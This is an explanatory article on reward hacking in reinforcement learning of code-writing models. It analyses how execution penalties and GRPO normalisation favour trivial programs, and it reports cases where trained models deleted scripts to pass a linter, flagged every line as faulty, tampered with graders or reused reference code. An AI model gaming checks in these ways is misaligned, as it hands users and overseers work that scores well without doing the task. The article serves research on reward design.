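# Reward hacking under execution penalties in code-generating agents, and the effect of supervised warm-up

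## How code-writing models are trained on execution results

Reward hacking under execution penalties is a failure that can arise when developers train a code-writing model by running its programs. In this form of reinforcement learning, a grader scores the result of each run, and training makes the model more likely to write programs that score higher. Graders often give a low or negative score to a program that crashes. The model can then settle on programs that almost never crash but do almost nothing useful.

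Much of the evidence comes from computer-aided design (CAD), where the program is a script that builds a three-dimensional part, usually with the Python library CadQuery. CAD graders tend to award partial credit, so a plain box submitted in place of a gear housing earns some credit for overlapping with the housing.

### One training step

In *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026) trained an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters to turn engineering drawings into CadQuery scripts. The model receives a drawing with front, top and right views of a part, together with a short instruction to produce the code, and writes a script. The script then runs; most systems of this kind use a sandbox, an isolated process in which a bad program can do no damage. The grader compares the resulting solid with the true part by intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the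 two solids share divided by the volume that they cover together. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. A script that fails to parse, crashes or yields no valid solid gets a reward of 0.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from those probabilities, and the reward is the number the grader returns for it. Joglekar and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per drawing. Running code and building a solid are not differentiable, so the training procedure cannot work backwards from a wrong dimension to the model's weights and has only the reward as information about each script.

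Suppose the drawing shows a stepped block with rounded edges that fills 60 percent of the rectangular box around it, and consider only four rollouts for brevity. The first script builds the steps but gets one height wrong, and reaches an IoU of 0.8. The second and third scripts build only the surrounding box. That box contains the whole part, so the IoU is the part's volume divided by the box's, which is 0.6. The fourth script attempts the whole part, including the rounded edges, but specifies a radius that is impossible for the edge. The CAD library raises an error and produces no solid, so the reward is 0.

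### From rewards to an update

The update makes some of these scripts more probable and others less so. A widely used rule for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same task. The result is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

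Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. In the example, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantage is 1.0 for the stepped block, 0.33 for each box and −1.67 for the failed script. Training makes scripts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

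A reward of zero can therefore still make a script less likely. The failed script scored 0 and received the largest adjustment of the four, a downward one, because the other three scored higher. If all four had crashed, every reward would have equalled the mean and no script would have become more or less likely, whether the grader scores a crash as 0 or −10.

The advantage also applies to the whole program. *KernelZero* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to write code for graphics processors, assigns the same advantage to every token (word fragment) in an output. Under that rule, the correct steps in the fourth script become less likely along with the one bad radius.

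Two further terms restrain the update. Clipping uses the ratio of an output's new probability to its probability when the policy produced it. Once that ratio leaves a set band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, commonly the model from which reinforcement learning started. *CodeScaler* (2026), a study that trains code models with a learned grader, found the KL term useful for stability and notes that some recent work leaves it out.

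The CAD studies tend to use a simpler version. The loss that Joglekar and colleagues minimise has no clipping or KL term, and their advantage subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages would be 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. Without that division, larger rewards and penalties produce larger advantages.

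### Supervised fine-tuning and warm-up

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces occasionally. If a model never writes a working script, the grader can't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. Most developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example outputs. For CAD, the examples are drawings paired with correct scripts, and training raises the probability of each token in the correct script given the tokens before it. SFT doesn't run the scripts or use a reward to compute the loss.

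A warm-up is a training phase that prepares the model for the main reinforcement learning. Papers also call it a cold start, a term from DeepSeek. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, the term describes reinforcement learning that starts from a small amount of supervised data. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model for mathematics, coding and general reasoning, DeepSeek collected thousands of supervised examples. It also trained a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores.

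Supervised warm-up is nearly standard in CAD. Joglekar and colleagues started reinforcement learning from whichever of two fine-tuned models wrote scripts that ran more often and matched better on the new drawings, because they considered executable code very important for fast and stable training. Warm-up can also change which programs the policy ends up producing.

### How designers score a failed run

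A program can fail in several ways. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 17,900 working CadQuery programs for industrial parts, after discarding programs that did not parse or import, raised an exception, ran for more than 30 seconds or produced a solid with practically no volume. Training rewards often give all such failures the same score. The simplest choice is zero, as in *Ortho2CAD*. The alternative is a negative score, called an execution penalty.

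Penalties of this kind predate large language models. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) trained a small recurrent network to write programs in BF, a language with eight commands. When the interpreter ran in strict mode, a program with unmatched brackets got a small negative reward. So did any program that ran past 5,000 steps, as a guard against infinite loops. They found that the network discovered programs more easily with strict mode off, when the interpreter ignored unmatched brackets.

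Six years later, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, let a language model revise its solution to a programming problem over up to three attempts. In early experiments, the model sometimes produced invalid code in the attempts before the last, so they deducted 0.2 for each such response. This penalty was small compared with the full point the model lost for failing the tests at the end.

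The CAD penalties are much larger relative to the maximum reward. In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that produces a valid part on the first try. An earlier system trained only with supervision had failed on nearly one in ten inputs from a dataset of real-world objects, and working around this by generating ten candidates and keeping the best took ten times as much computation. Their reward combines a precision term, ten times the IoU, with a robustness term, −10 for any invalid script. Their update uses only the rollouts with the largest positive or negative advantages, so a lone crash among good scripts is almost certain to be included. In *CADEvolve*, Elistratov, Barannikov and colleagues (2026) used the same reward for a model trained on a wider range of CAD operations.

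In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) give a program a score of −1 if it runs but passes no tests and −2 if it fails to execute, because in their view code that cannot run gives no usable signal for learning. Their policy chooses how to edit the prompt, and a separate model with frozen weights writes the program.

| Study | Reward when the program runs | Reward when it fails |
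|---|---|---|
| Joglekar and colleagues | IoU, from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 × IoU + 0.2 × share of the part's essential operations used | −1 for parse errors |
| Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues; Elistratov and colleagues | 10 × IoU, from 0 to 10 | −10 |
| Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues | share of tests passed; −1 if none | −2 |
| Gehring and colleagues | at the end, 1 if all tests pass and −1 if any fails | −0.2 for each response without valid code |
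| Abolafia and colleagues | graded match with the expected output, roughly −1 to 1 | small negative score |

The failure penalties of −10 in *CADEvolve* and −1 in *BenchCAD* are proportionally the same, since each is as large as the reward for a perfect part. The reward for a program that runs but achieves nothing also matters. In the CAD rewards, such a program gets about zero, which in *CADEvolve* is about ten points more than a crash gets. Under the prompt-editing reward, it still loses a point.

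Penalties are popular, but it is less clear whether they are needed to get valid code. In *CADEvolve*, between 18 and 32 percent of outputs on three test sets were invalid after supervised training, and reinforcement learning with the −10 penalty reduced that share to between 0.2 and 2.3 percent. Joglekar and colleagues used a minimum reward of zero instead and reached 100 percent valid scripts on all four of their test sets of 100 drawings. Their model was already producing between 87 and 100 percent valid scripts before reinforcement learning, so comparing the two results does not isolate the penalty's effect. Still, their result shows that a reward of zero can be enough, as expected from GRPO's comparison of outputs within a group. A penalty also widens the reward gap between a script that crashes and one that produces a plain box, so it can favour the box.

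### Reward hacking, trivial programs and tampering

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Developers adopted execution partly as a defence against it. For mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules, such as a compiler and a set of test cases, after observing that learned graders were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Such checks are harder to exploit than a neural network, but they cover only what someone has specified.

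The surrounding box in the example is a trivial program, meaning code that runs reliably but contributes little or nothing to the task. The fourth script, with its rounded edges, is an ambitious program, one that attempts the intended part and fails more often as a result. The grader measured the box's overlap correctly, and the script did not tamper with the grader. The weakness is in the reward, which gives 0.6 to a shape that no engineer could use. One box in one rollout proves little, but it becomes reward hacking when training makes the policy produce boxes habitually because they are rewarded.

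*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines tampering as modifying code or state that the evaluation depends on, for instance by editing the script that checks the answer or replacing a function that the script imports. The benchmark gives models multi-step data and programming tasks with access to a shell and files. It flags tampering and five other kinds of exploit, such as copying answers from stray metadata or fabricating an intermediate file to skip the work of producing it.

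Among 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, offer the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, exploited the tasks in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited them in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). Thaman calls this strong evidence about training dominated by reinforcement learning, but observational, because the two models differ in their whole post-training. R1-Zero's lack of supervised fine-tuning could explain part of the gap. The result also does not bear on execution penalties, because the reward described for R1-Zero adds a score for correct answers to one for correct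 format and does not separately penalize code that fails to run.

Another result from the same benchmark is closer to the case of the trivial program. When Thaman made the honest solution longer without changing the available shortcuts, exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Protecting the grader's files, enforcing strict output formats and verifying each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with no significant loss of task success. But protecting the grader's files would not lower the score of a plain box, which gets 0.6 without access to them.

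## Why a penalty for failed runs can favour a trivial program

A plain box earns the same partial credit whether the grader scores a crash as 0 or as −10. But the larger penalty lowers the average score of scripts that attempt the whole part, because they crash more often. Whether training favours the box depends on how the average scores of the two approaches compare, crashes included.

### The break-even penalty

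Suppose the policy can write only two types of program for a task. The trivial program runs with probability $p_s$ (s for safe) and scores $q_s$ when it runs. The ambitious program runs with probability $p_a$ and scores $q_a$. A failed run gets a reward of $-c$, so $c = 0$ is a zero floor. The trivial program has the higher expected reward when

$$p_s q_s - (1 - p_s)c > p_a q_a - (1 - p_a)c$$

Moving the terms in $c$ to the left gives $(p_s - p_a)c > p_a q_a - p_s q_s$. The trivial program runs more often, so $p_s - p_a$ is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

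$$c > \frac{p_a q_a - p_s q_s}{p_s - p_a}$$

The numerator is how much more reward the ambitious program expects to earn than the trivial one when failed runs score zero, and the denominator is how much more often it fails. If the penalty for a failed run is larger than this ratio, the trivial program has the higher expected reward.

Suppose a part fills 30 percent of its surrounding box. A script for the box runs 98 percent of the time and scores 0.3 when it runs. A script for the real part runs only 40 percent of the time but scores 0.9 when it does. The box script has the higher expected reward once the penalty $c$ exceeds (0.36 − 0.294) / 0.58, or about 0.11. With $c = 1$, the expected reward is 0.27 for the box script and −0.24 for the real attempt. On this scale, the −10 penalty that Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues used corresponds to $c = 1$.

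With $c = 0$ the order reverses, and the ambitious script leads by 0.36 to 0.294. The lead is narrow, and it depends on the success rate. A rearranged form of the condition makes this easier to see. The trivial program wins when

$$\frac{p_a}{p_s} < \frac{q_s + c}{q_a + c}$$

In the example, the ambitious script must run more than 33 percent of the time to earn the higher expected reward when a failed run scores zero, and more than 67 percent of the time when $c = 1$. Removing the penalty lowers this threshold but does not eliminate it, so a model that gets the real part to run only one time in four still does better with boxes. As $c$ grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the quality of the part eventually stops mattering and the program that runs more often earns more.

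The other extreme is a reward that consists only of a penalty. Then $q_s$ and $q_a$ are both zero, the threshold is zero, and any penalty favours the behaviour that fails least, which is usually attempting nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. With only a penalty for steps that raised an error, success fell to about zero in all three training runs. When they added a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success. None of the three reward schemes without a penalty collapsed in any run.

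This confirms the arithmetic only in the extreme case, since nothing in the penalty-only reward favoured a finished proof. Li and Shi also combined a penalty with an outcome reward, on tasks where a smaller model issues shell commands. With both, the model took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 with the outcome reward alone. But the penalty applied to destructive commands, which a model can avoid without giving up on the task. A model penalised for every failed run has fewer ways to avoid the penalty while still attempting the hard part.

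### One update in a group of eight

GRPO uses sampled rewards, which can differ considerably from expected rewards. For example, a group of eight rollouts for the same part might contain five ambitious scripts that crash, two scripts that produce a box, and one ambitious script that runs.

| Rollouts | Reward, failure at −1 | Advantage | Reward, failure at 0 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ambitious failures | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.63 |
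| Two trivial programs | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| One ambitious success | 0.9 | 1.79 | 0.9 | 2.39 |

The boxes score 0.3 with or without the penalty, but the penalty more than doubles their advantage. It lowers the group mean from 0.19 to −0.44, so a mediocre score is now well above average. It also raises the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.75, which shrinks the advantage of the one real success.

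That success is the group's best result and still gets the largest upward push of any single rollout, but the five failures outweigh it. The advantages of the six ambitious programs add up to −1.98 with the penalty and −0.76 without it. Because advantages within a group always sum to zero, those of the two boxes add up to +1.98 and +0.76. If the policy chose between the two types using one adjustable score for each, these sums would give the direction and relative size of the change in each score. The penalty would then make the push away from ambitious programs 2.6 times as strong.

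This group is somewhat unlucky. At a success rate of 40 percent, six ambitious attempts would produce 2.4 successes on average, and the draw above has one. Changing only the number of successes gives these totals for the ambitious class:

| Ambitious successes out of six | Sum of advantages, failure at −1 | Sum of advantages, failure at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −1.21 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.63 | +0.57 |
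| 4 | −0.06 | +1.15 |

At that rate, two and three successes are the most likely results. With a floor of zero, either result leaves the ambitious class level or ahead. With the penalty, the class loses ground even when four of the six attempts succeed.

Many CAD systems skip the division by the standard deviation. Without it, lowering the failure score from 0 to −1 would raise the advantage of each box in the original group from 0.11 to 0.74, and the total push against ambitious scripts would grow by a factor of 6.6 instead of 2.6.

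### When the size of the penalty cancels

With the division in place, there is a common case in which the penalty makes no difference at all. Suppose every rollout in a group gets one of two rewards, a high one $H$ or a low one $L$, and a share $k$ of the group gets the high one. The mean is $L + k(H - L)$ and the standard deviation is $(H - L)\sqrt{k(1-k)}$. The gap $H - L$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels:

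$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-k}{k}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{1-k}}$$

Only the share of high-scoring rollouts remains. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a study of models that run code while solving mathematics problems, derives the same expressions for rewards that are either 1 or 0.

If five ambitious scripts crash and three boxes score 0.3, each box has an advantage of 1.29 and each crash has −0.77, whether the failure score is 0, −1 or −10. Replacing the penalty with a zero floor therefore changes nothing in such groups, which are likely to be common early in training, when scripts for hard parts almost never run. Likewise, if a grader only passes or fails programs, scoring a failure as −1 instead of 0 does not change the normalized advantages, as long as a crash and a wrong answer get the same score.

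The penalty matters once the group contains a third reward value, such as an ambitious success alongside the boxes and crashes. Even then, a very large penalty nearly recreates the two-value case. If a failure scored −10 in the group of eight while a perfect part still scored 1, the boxes would have an advantage of 1.25 and the ambitious success 1.37. The crashes would account for nearly all the variation in the group, so the update would favour a good part only slightly more than a box.

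### The feedback loop

An update that makes ambitious programs rarer also makes ambitious successes rarer in the next batch of rollouts. Suppose the policy attempts an ambitious program in 75 percent of rollouts and succeeds in 40 percent of those attempts. About 6 percent of groups of eight rollouts will then contain no ambitious success. If attempts fall to 10 percent of rollouts, the figure rises to 72 percent, even though the policy is as skilled as before. Any ambitious rollouts in those groups have failed, so the update can only make ambitious programs less likely or leave their probability unchanged.

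The policy's skill is unlikely to hold steady either. It improves at a difficult operation when some attempts succeed and the update makes them more likely, so fewer attempts mean less practice. If $p_a$ falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the threshold in the worked example drops from 0.11 to 0.03. If $p_a$ falls below about 0.33, the threshold is negative, and the box has the higher expected reward even when failed runs score zero. A penalty can therefore start a decline that continues after a designer removes the penalty.

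Dividing by the standard deviation also pushes training towards the box, though less obviously. Suppose that late in training, a group contains seven boxes that all run and one ambitious attempt. Because the group has only two reward values, the attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, whatever the penalty. Under a zero floor, a successful attempt scores 0.6 more than the box and a crash scores only 0.3 less, but the division discards that difference. The attempt's average advantage is therefore positive only if it succeeds more than half the time. At a 40 percent success rate it is negative, although the attempt's expected reward under a zero floor is higher than the box's. Without the division, the average advantage would be slightly positive. The threshold formula gives the program with the higher expected reward, but a normalized update doesn't always favour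 that program.

*Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes the loop in a model that learns to use visual operations while it reasons about images. The model handles these operations badly at first, so it gets more negative feedback when it uses them than when it reasons in text. As a result, it stops exploring the operations before it has mastered them. The researchers call this a learning trap and counter it with a bonus for attempting the operations. The parallel with a plain box is only partial, because reasoning in text is a legitimate method and often a good one. But the dynamics are the same, and they don't require an explicit penalty for failed operations.

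If the loop runs to its end, the policy stops sampling ambitious programs, and no reward can bring them back. Li and Shi showed this difficulty in a task where the model had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. Otherwise, the write would report success but do nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success. One of them gave credit for the missing step, but the model never took that step, so it never received the credit. A single demonstration was enough to get learning started. In their task the behavior was missing from the start, whereas a policy that has fallen back on boxes once wrote ambitious programs and may still occasionally do so.

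### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats the success rates as fixed, but training is meant to change them. A large penalty does not always lead to collapse, because $p_a$ can rise faster than the penalty pushes the policy toward trivial programs. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues trained with $c = 1$, and on a dataset of real-world objects shown from several viewpoints, invalid outputs fell from 7.7 to 0.1 percent while average IoU rose from 56.1 to 65.0 percent. Elistratov and colleagues used the same reward and also got fewer invalid outputs, while IoU on one test set rose from 72.1 to 92.6 percent. If the policies had retreated to boxes, IoU would have fallen along with the number of crashes. Both models had supervised training first, which can raise $p_a$ before the penalty applies.

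Elistratov and colleagues' results also fit the assumption that attempting more complex programs makes failure more likely. Their model matched the shapes better than Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues' on all three test sets, but its invalid rate was slightly higher on two of them (0.5 against 0.1 percent on one) and slightly lower on the third. They attribute the extra failures to more frequent use of complex operations, which are more prone to geometric collisions, but they did not test that explanation separately.

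The two program types also affect each other because the same weights produce both. Practice on an easy part can improve the attempt at a hard one, and reinforcing the opening lines of a box script may help every script that starts the same way. A policy also has many options between a box and a perfect part. For example, it can build the main body and leave out only the operation most likely to fail.

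The same formula applies to that smaller choice. Suppose a script without rounded edges always runs and reaches an IoU of 0.80, and adding the edges would raise it to 0.82. Under a zero floor, adding them raises the expected reward only if the extra operation fails less than 2.4 percent of the time. With $c = 1$, the limit is 1.1 percent. Rounded edges change a part's volume very little, so a policy graded on volume has a strong incentive to omit them with or without a penalty. A policy could lose its difficult operations one at a time in this way while its average score stayed high.

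Real graders may also distinguish between kinds of failure. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast code, scores a program by how far it gets. A response with no usable program scores −0.05, one that does not compile scores 0, one that crashes scores 0.05, and one that runs but prints the wrong output scores 0.10. A single $c$ cannot represent this scale. Under it, a trivial program gains at most 0.05 by running instead of crashing, and GRPO still has different scores to compare when every program in the group is wrong but they fail in different ways.

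Some systems also leave rollouts out of the update. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues, for example, keep only those with the largest advantages. In the group of eight, this would drop the five crashes first, because crashes are so common there that their advantages are the smallest. The boxes and the successful attempt would remain, all with positive advantages, and the successful attempt would have the largest. Training could then discourage ambitious programs less, but it would still do little to discourage boxes.

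### Evidence from models that run code while reasoning

The most direct evidence on this mechanism comes from mathematics tasks, where a model can write a short program, read its output and continue reasoning. In these tasks, the safe way to avoid a failed run is often to write simpler code or none at all.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025) tested an explicit penalty in *ToRL*. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, and in one variant they deducted 0.5 from any response that contained code that would not run. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They suggest that it may encourage overly simple code, which avoids errors but is less useful for solving the problem. This closely matches the trivial-program hypothesis, but they did not measure how simple the code became, and the lack of improvement could have other causes. In their default setup, with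 only the answer reward, the share of responses with code rose from 40 to 80 percent over the first 100 steps, and the share of code that ran without errors also rose.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines what happens to code calls when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for a failed run. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps. Each step used 16 problems and eight attempts per problem, with up to eight turns in an attempt. The researchers added up the advantages on all the tokens in code calls and divided the sum by the total number of tokens in the update. They call the result the tool credit. If it is negative, the update as a whole discourages the calls that the model made.

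If the final answer is wrong, a call that ran perfectly gets the same negative advantage as the rest of the attempt. The version of GRPO in the study also counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. Under that rule, the tool credit for one problem is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ are the average numbers of code-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. The credit is negative exactly when incorrect attempts contain more of these tokens per turn, and this can happen even if most attempts are correct.

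In an invented example, two correct attempts each make one 50-token call and then answer, taking two turns. Two incorrect attempts each make three such calls and then answer, taking four turns. The correct attempts have an advantage of 1.41 and the incorrect ones −0.71. The correct attempts contain 100 call tokens in total and the incorrect ones 300, so the advantages summed over call tokens come to about 141 − 212, or −71. The update therefore discourages calling, even though half the attempts succeeded and all the calls were the same length.

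The real run showed this imbalance: incorrect attempts had more call tokens per turn than correct ones in 468 of the 500 batches, by an average of 24 tokens up to step 200 and 122 after it. The tool credit was negative in 404 batches. The share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4 percent in the first period to 48.4 percent in the second. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0 percent at step 200 and dropped to 26.6 percent by step 500, below the 35 percent of a reference model that did not use code.

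Retries help explain the imbalance. At step 500, the model made another call in the next turn after 89.4 percent of failed first runs and 11.9 percent of successful ones. A failed call therefore tends to lead to more calls, and if the answer is still wrong, all of them get a negative advantage, including a retry that fixed the error. The two-program model omits this effect because it penalises the policy only once for a failure.

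Much of the negative credit, however, came from the way the update averages over tokens. This averaging gives longer attempts more weight, and incorrect attempts with many retries are long. When the researchers recomputed the credit with equal weight for each attempt, it was negative in only 8.2 percent of batches. The 80.8 percent figure therefore depends on an implementation choice and is not a general property of GRPO.

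The run also differs from the feedback loop in that the model kept calling code, in 67.8 percent of attempts up to step 200 and 72.1 percent afterwards. Only the success rate of the calls, the counterpart of $p_a$, fell. Another comparison in the study does show a model almost abandoning code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with an earlier method called ReTool, called code in only 1.5 percent of attempts over the first 100 steps, compared with 75.8 percent when trained with the study's own method. Training accuracy was almost identical, at 49.2 and 48.1 percent, so the training reward could not be used to tell that one of the two models had almost stopped calling code.

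One component of TACA, the study's method, raises the advantages on code-call tokens just enough to bring a negative average up to zero. Removing only that component lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 33.2 to 30.3 percent. This suggests that the negative credit causes harm, although the study used a single training seed and the three-point gap could partly reflect chance.

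## The trivial programs that trained agents settle on

A plain box is one form of trivial program, and reports of other training runs describe three broader kinds. In the first, the model omits or deletes code until little remains that could fail. In the second, it uses an existing solution instead of writing its own. In the third, it writes no code or only code that does nothing. Few of these reports give the frequency of the behaviour, and most of the rewards involved have a minimum of zero and no execution penalty.

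### Programs that shrink

Data preparation turns messy source tables into one clean table that an analyst can use. In *DeepPrep*, Fan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to build the sequence of operations for this, called a pipeline. The model chooses among 31 operators, such as joining two tables or converting dates to a common format. It writes part of a pipeline, receives the resulting tables or an error message, and can return to an earlier state to try something else.

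The reward is a weighted sum of three scores. The outcome score is 1 if the final table matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise. If the match is not exact, a partial score measures how similar the two tables are. The process score comes from a second language model, which judges whether the pipeline follows the stated plan, whether the agent responds to errors and whether it had good reason to backtrack. The reward includes no penalty for pipelines that crash.

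Fan and colleagues then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after a supervised warm-up. The table shows results on new tasks from the training source (Synth-Spider) and on tasks built from a different set of databases (Synth-Bird). A task counts as completed if the model returns a non-empty table without a runtime error and within the turn limit.

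| Scores in the reward | Synth-Spider, correct | Synth-Spider, completed | Synth-Bird, correct | Synth-Bird, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, partial and process | 65.99% | 97.46% | 53.39% | 92.78% |
| Outcome and partial | 64.54% | 96.96% | 51.67% | 92.31% |
| Outcome only | 61.85% | 98.71% | 47.15% | 95.57% |

When trained on the outcome score alone, the model completed the most tasks but got the fewest right. On Synth-Bird it returned a wrong table for 48 percent of tasks, compared with 39 percent under the full reward. Fan and colleagues infer that the agent avoids complex exploration and backtracking to reduce the risk of runtime errors. Their text mislabels this ablation as the one without the outcome and partial scores, but the sentence discusses relying solely on outcome rewards and cites figures from the bottom row of the table.

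The inference is plausible, but it does not follow from the reward. Under the outcome score, a wrong table and a crash both get 0, so the policy gains nothing by finishing a task wrongly. The partial score does reward this, because a wrong table gets some credit and a crash gets none, yet the models trained with it completed fewer tasks. Perhaps simple pipelines were right often enough on easy tasks for training to reinforce them everywhere. The gap is also small, at 1.25 percentage points on Synth-Spider, or about 25 of 2,008 tasks. Fan and colleagues do not report how long the trained models' pipelines were or how often the models backtracked, either of which would test the idea directly.

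The reported pipeline lengths describe training data. In Parrot, an older public dataset, pipelines have between 1 and 8 operators and most are short. Synth-Spider's have between 1 and 28, and many more of them are medium or long. On Synth-Bird, Qwen3-8B scored 37.0 points higher in accuracy and 42.6 points higher in completion after training on Synth-Spider than after training on Parrot. The model trained on short pipelines therefore failed to finish many of the longer tasks, whereas a model that had learned to avoid errors by writing trivial programs would have finished them with a poor table.

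If the outcome score does encourage caution, the effect appeared only in a model that could already write working pipelines. A model trained on the outcome score alone, with no warm-up, completed 76.54 percent of tasks, against 98.71 percent for the warmed-up model with the same reward. Warm-up had two stages, one for the syntax of the operators and one for the procedure of planning and backtracking. Before any reinforcement learning, leaving out the syntax stage lowered accuracy on Synth-Spider from 60.66 to 59.65 percent and completion from 91.63 to 90.54 percent.

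The partial score leaves a clearer opening for a trivial program. It is the average of three similarities:

$$R_{\text{part}} = \frac{S_{\text{columns}} + S_{\text{rows}} + S_{\text{cells}}}{3}$$

$S_{\text{columns}}$ is the number of column names the two tables share divided by the number of distinct names in both. $S_{\text{rows}}$ is 1 when the tables have equally many rows and falls as the numbers diverge. $S_{\text{cells}}$ is the share of matching values in the shared columns. Suppose every column in the source table has the wrong name and every value needs cleaning. A pipeline that only renames the columns scores 1, 1 and 0, for a partial reward of 0.67. A pipeline that cleans every value but keeps the old names has no shared columns to compare, so it would presumably get credit only for its row count, or 0.33, which is half the reward for a harder job.

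Fan and colleagues write that without the process score, the policy learns to satisfy superficial requirements on the table's structure, for instance by renaming columns, and neglects the actual transformation. As evidence, they report that accuracy fell by 1.45 points on Synth-Spider and 1.72 on Synth-Bird. They don't report how many pipelines only rename columns, and other causes could produce a drop of that size.

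Deleting code is a cruder way to shrink a program. In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to repair insecure scripts in PowerShell, the language administrators use to automate Windows systems. The model receives a script, lists its security problems and writes a corrected version. Microsoft's PSScriptAnalyzer then checks the corrected version for rule violations without running it.

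While still adjusting the reward, Zhang and colleagues found checkpoints at which the model hid the problems in a script by deleting large parts of it, or all of it, since an empty script violates no rules. Other checkpoints exploited the score for the list of problems, for example by reporting every line from 1 to 1300 as faulty. This caught all the real faults and raised the score, which did not yet count false alarms. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened or give the earlier rewards in full, so it is unclear whether a missing script already carried a penalty when the deletions appeared.

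The final reward gives the model up to 20 points for the analysis and 10 for the repair, but about −20 for badly formatted output and about −10 for a missing or unparseable script. These penalties discourage empty files but do little against a script reduced to one harmless line, which parses and breaks no rules. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added a term that compares the model's repair with a reference repair, since a good repair usually changes only a line or two. They report finding fewer deletions on manual inspection afterwards.

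The main success rate rose from 77.6 to 86.6 percent during reinforcement learning, but this cannot confirm that the agent got better at repairing scripts. A repair counts as successful when PSScriptAnalyzer finds no warnings or errors, and a nearly empty script meets that standard.

The small model may also have learned to delete code from examples in the supervised warm-up, before any reward favoured deletion. GPT-4o wrote the reference repairs for the warm-up, and when Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of its repairs to insecure scripts by hand, they found that it had emptied two of the scripts. One was an administrative script several hundred lines long that needed only minor edits, such as writing out abbreviated command names. Among another 50 scripts, which needed no repair, GPT-4o replaced one with a comment stating that the script remained unchanged.

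### Programs that reuse the reference solution

Some tasks supply a correct program with the question. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives operations written in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, and has to write a faster replacement. The replacement should use custom kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. The grader checks the new program's output against the PyTorch version's and times both programs.

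Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models on 180 of these tasks with the reward

$$r = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

for a correct program and 0 for any other. $T$ is the running time, so the fraction is the speedup. A program that simply calls PyTorch is correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch, so it gets 1.3. An honest kernel that is correct but takes twice as long gets 0.8. To score more than the copy, a model has to beat a heavily optimised library.

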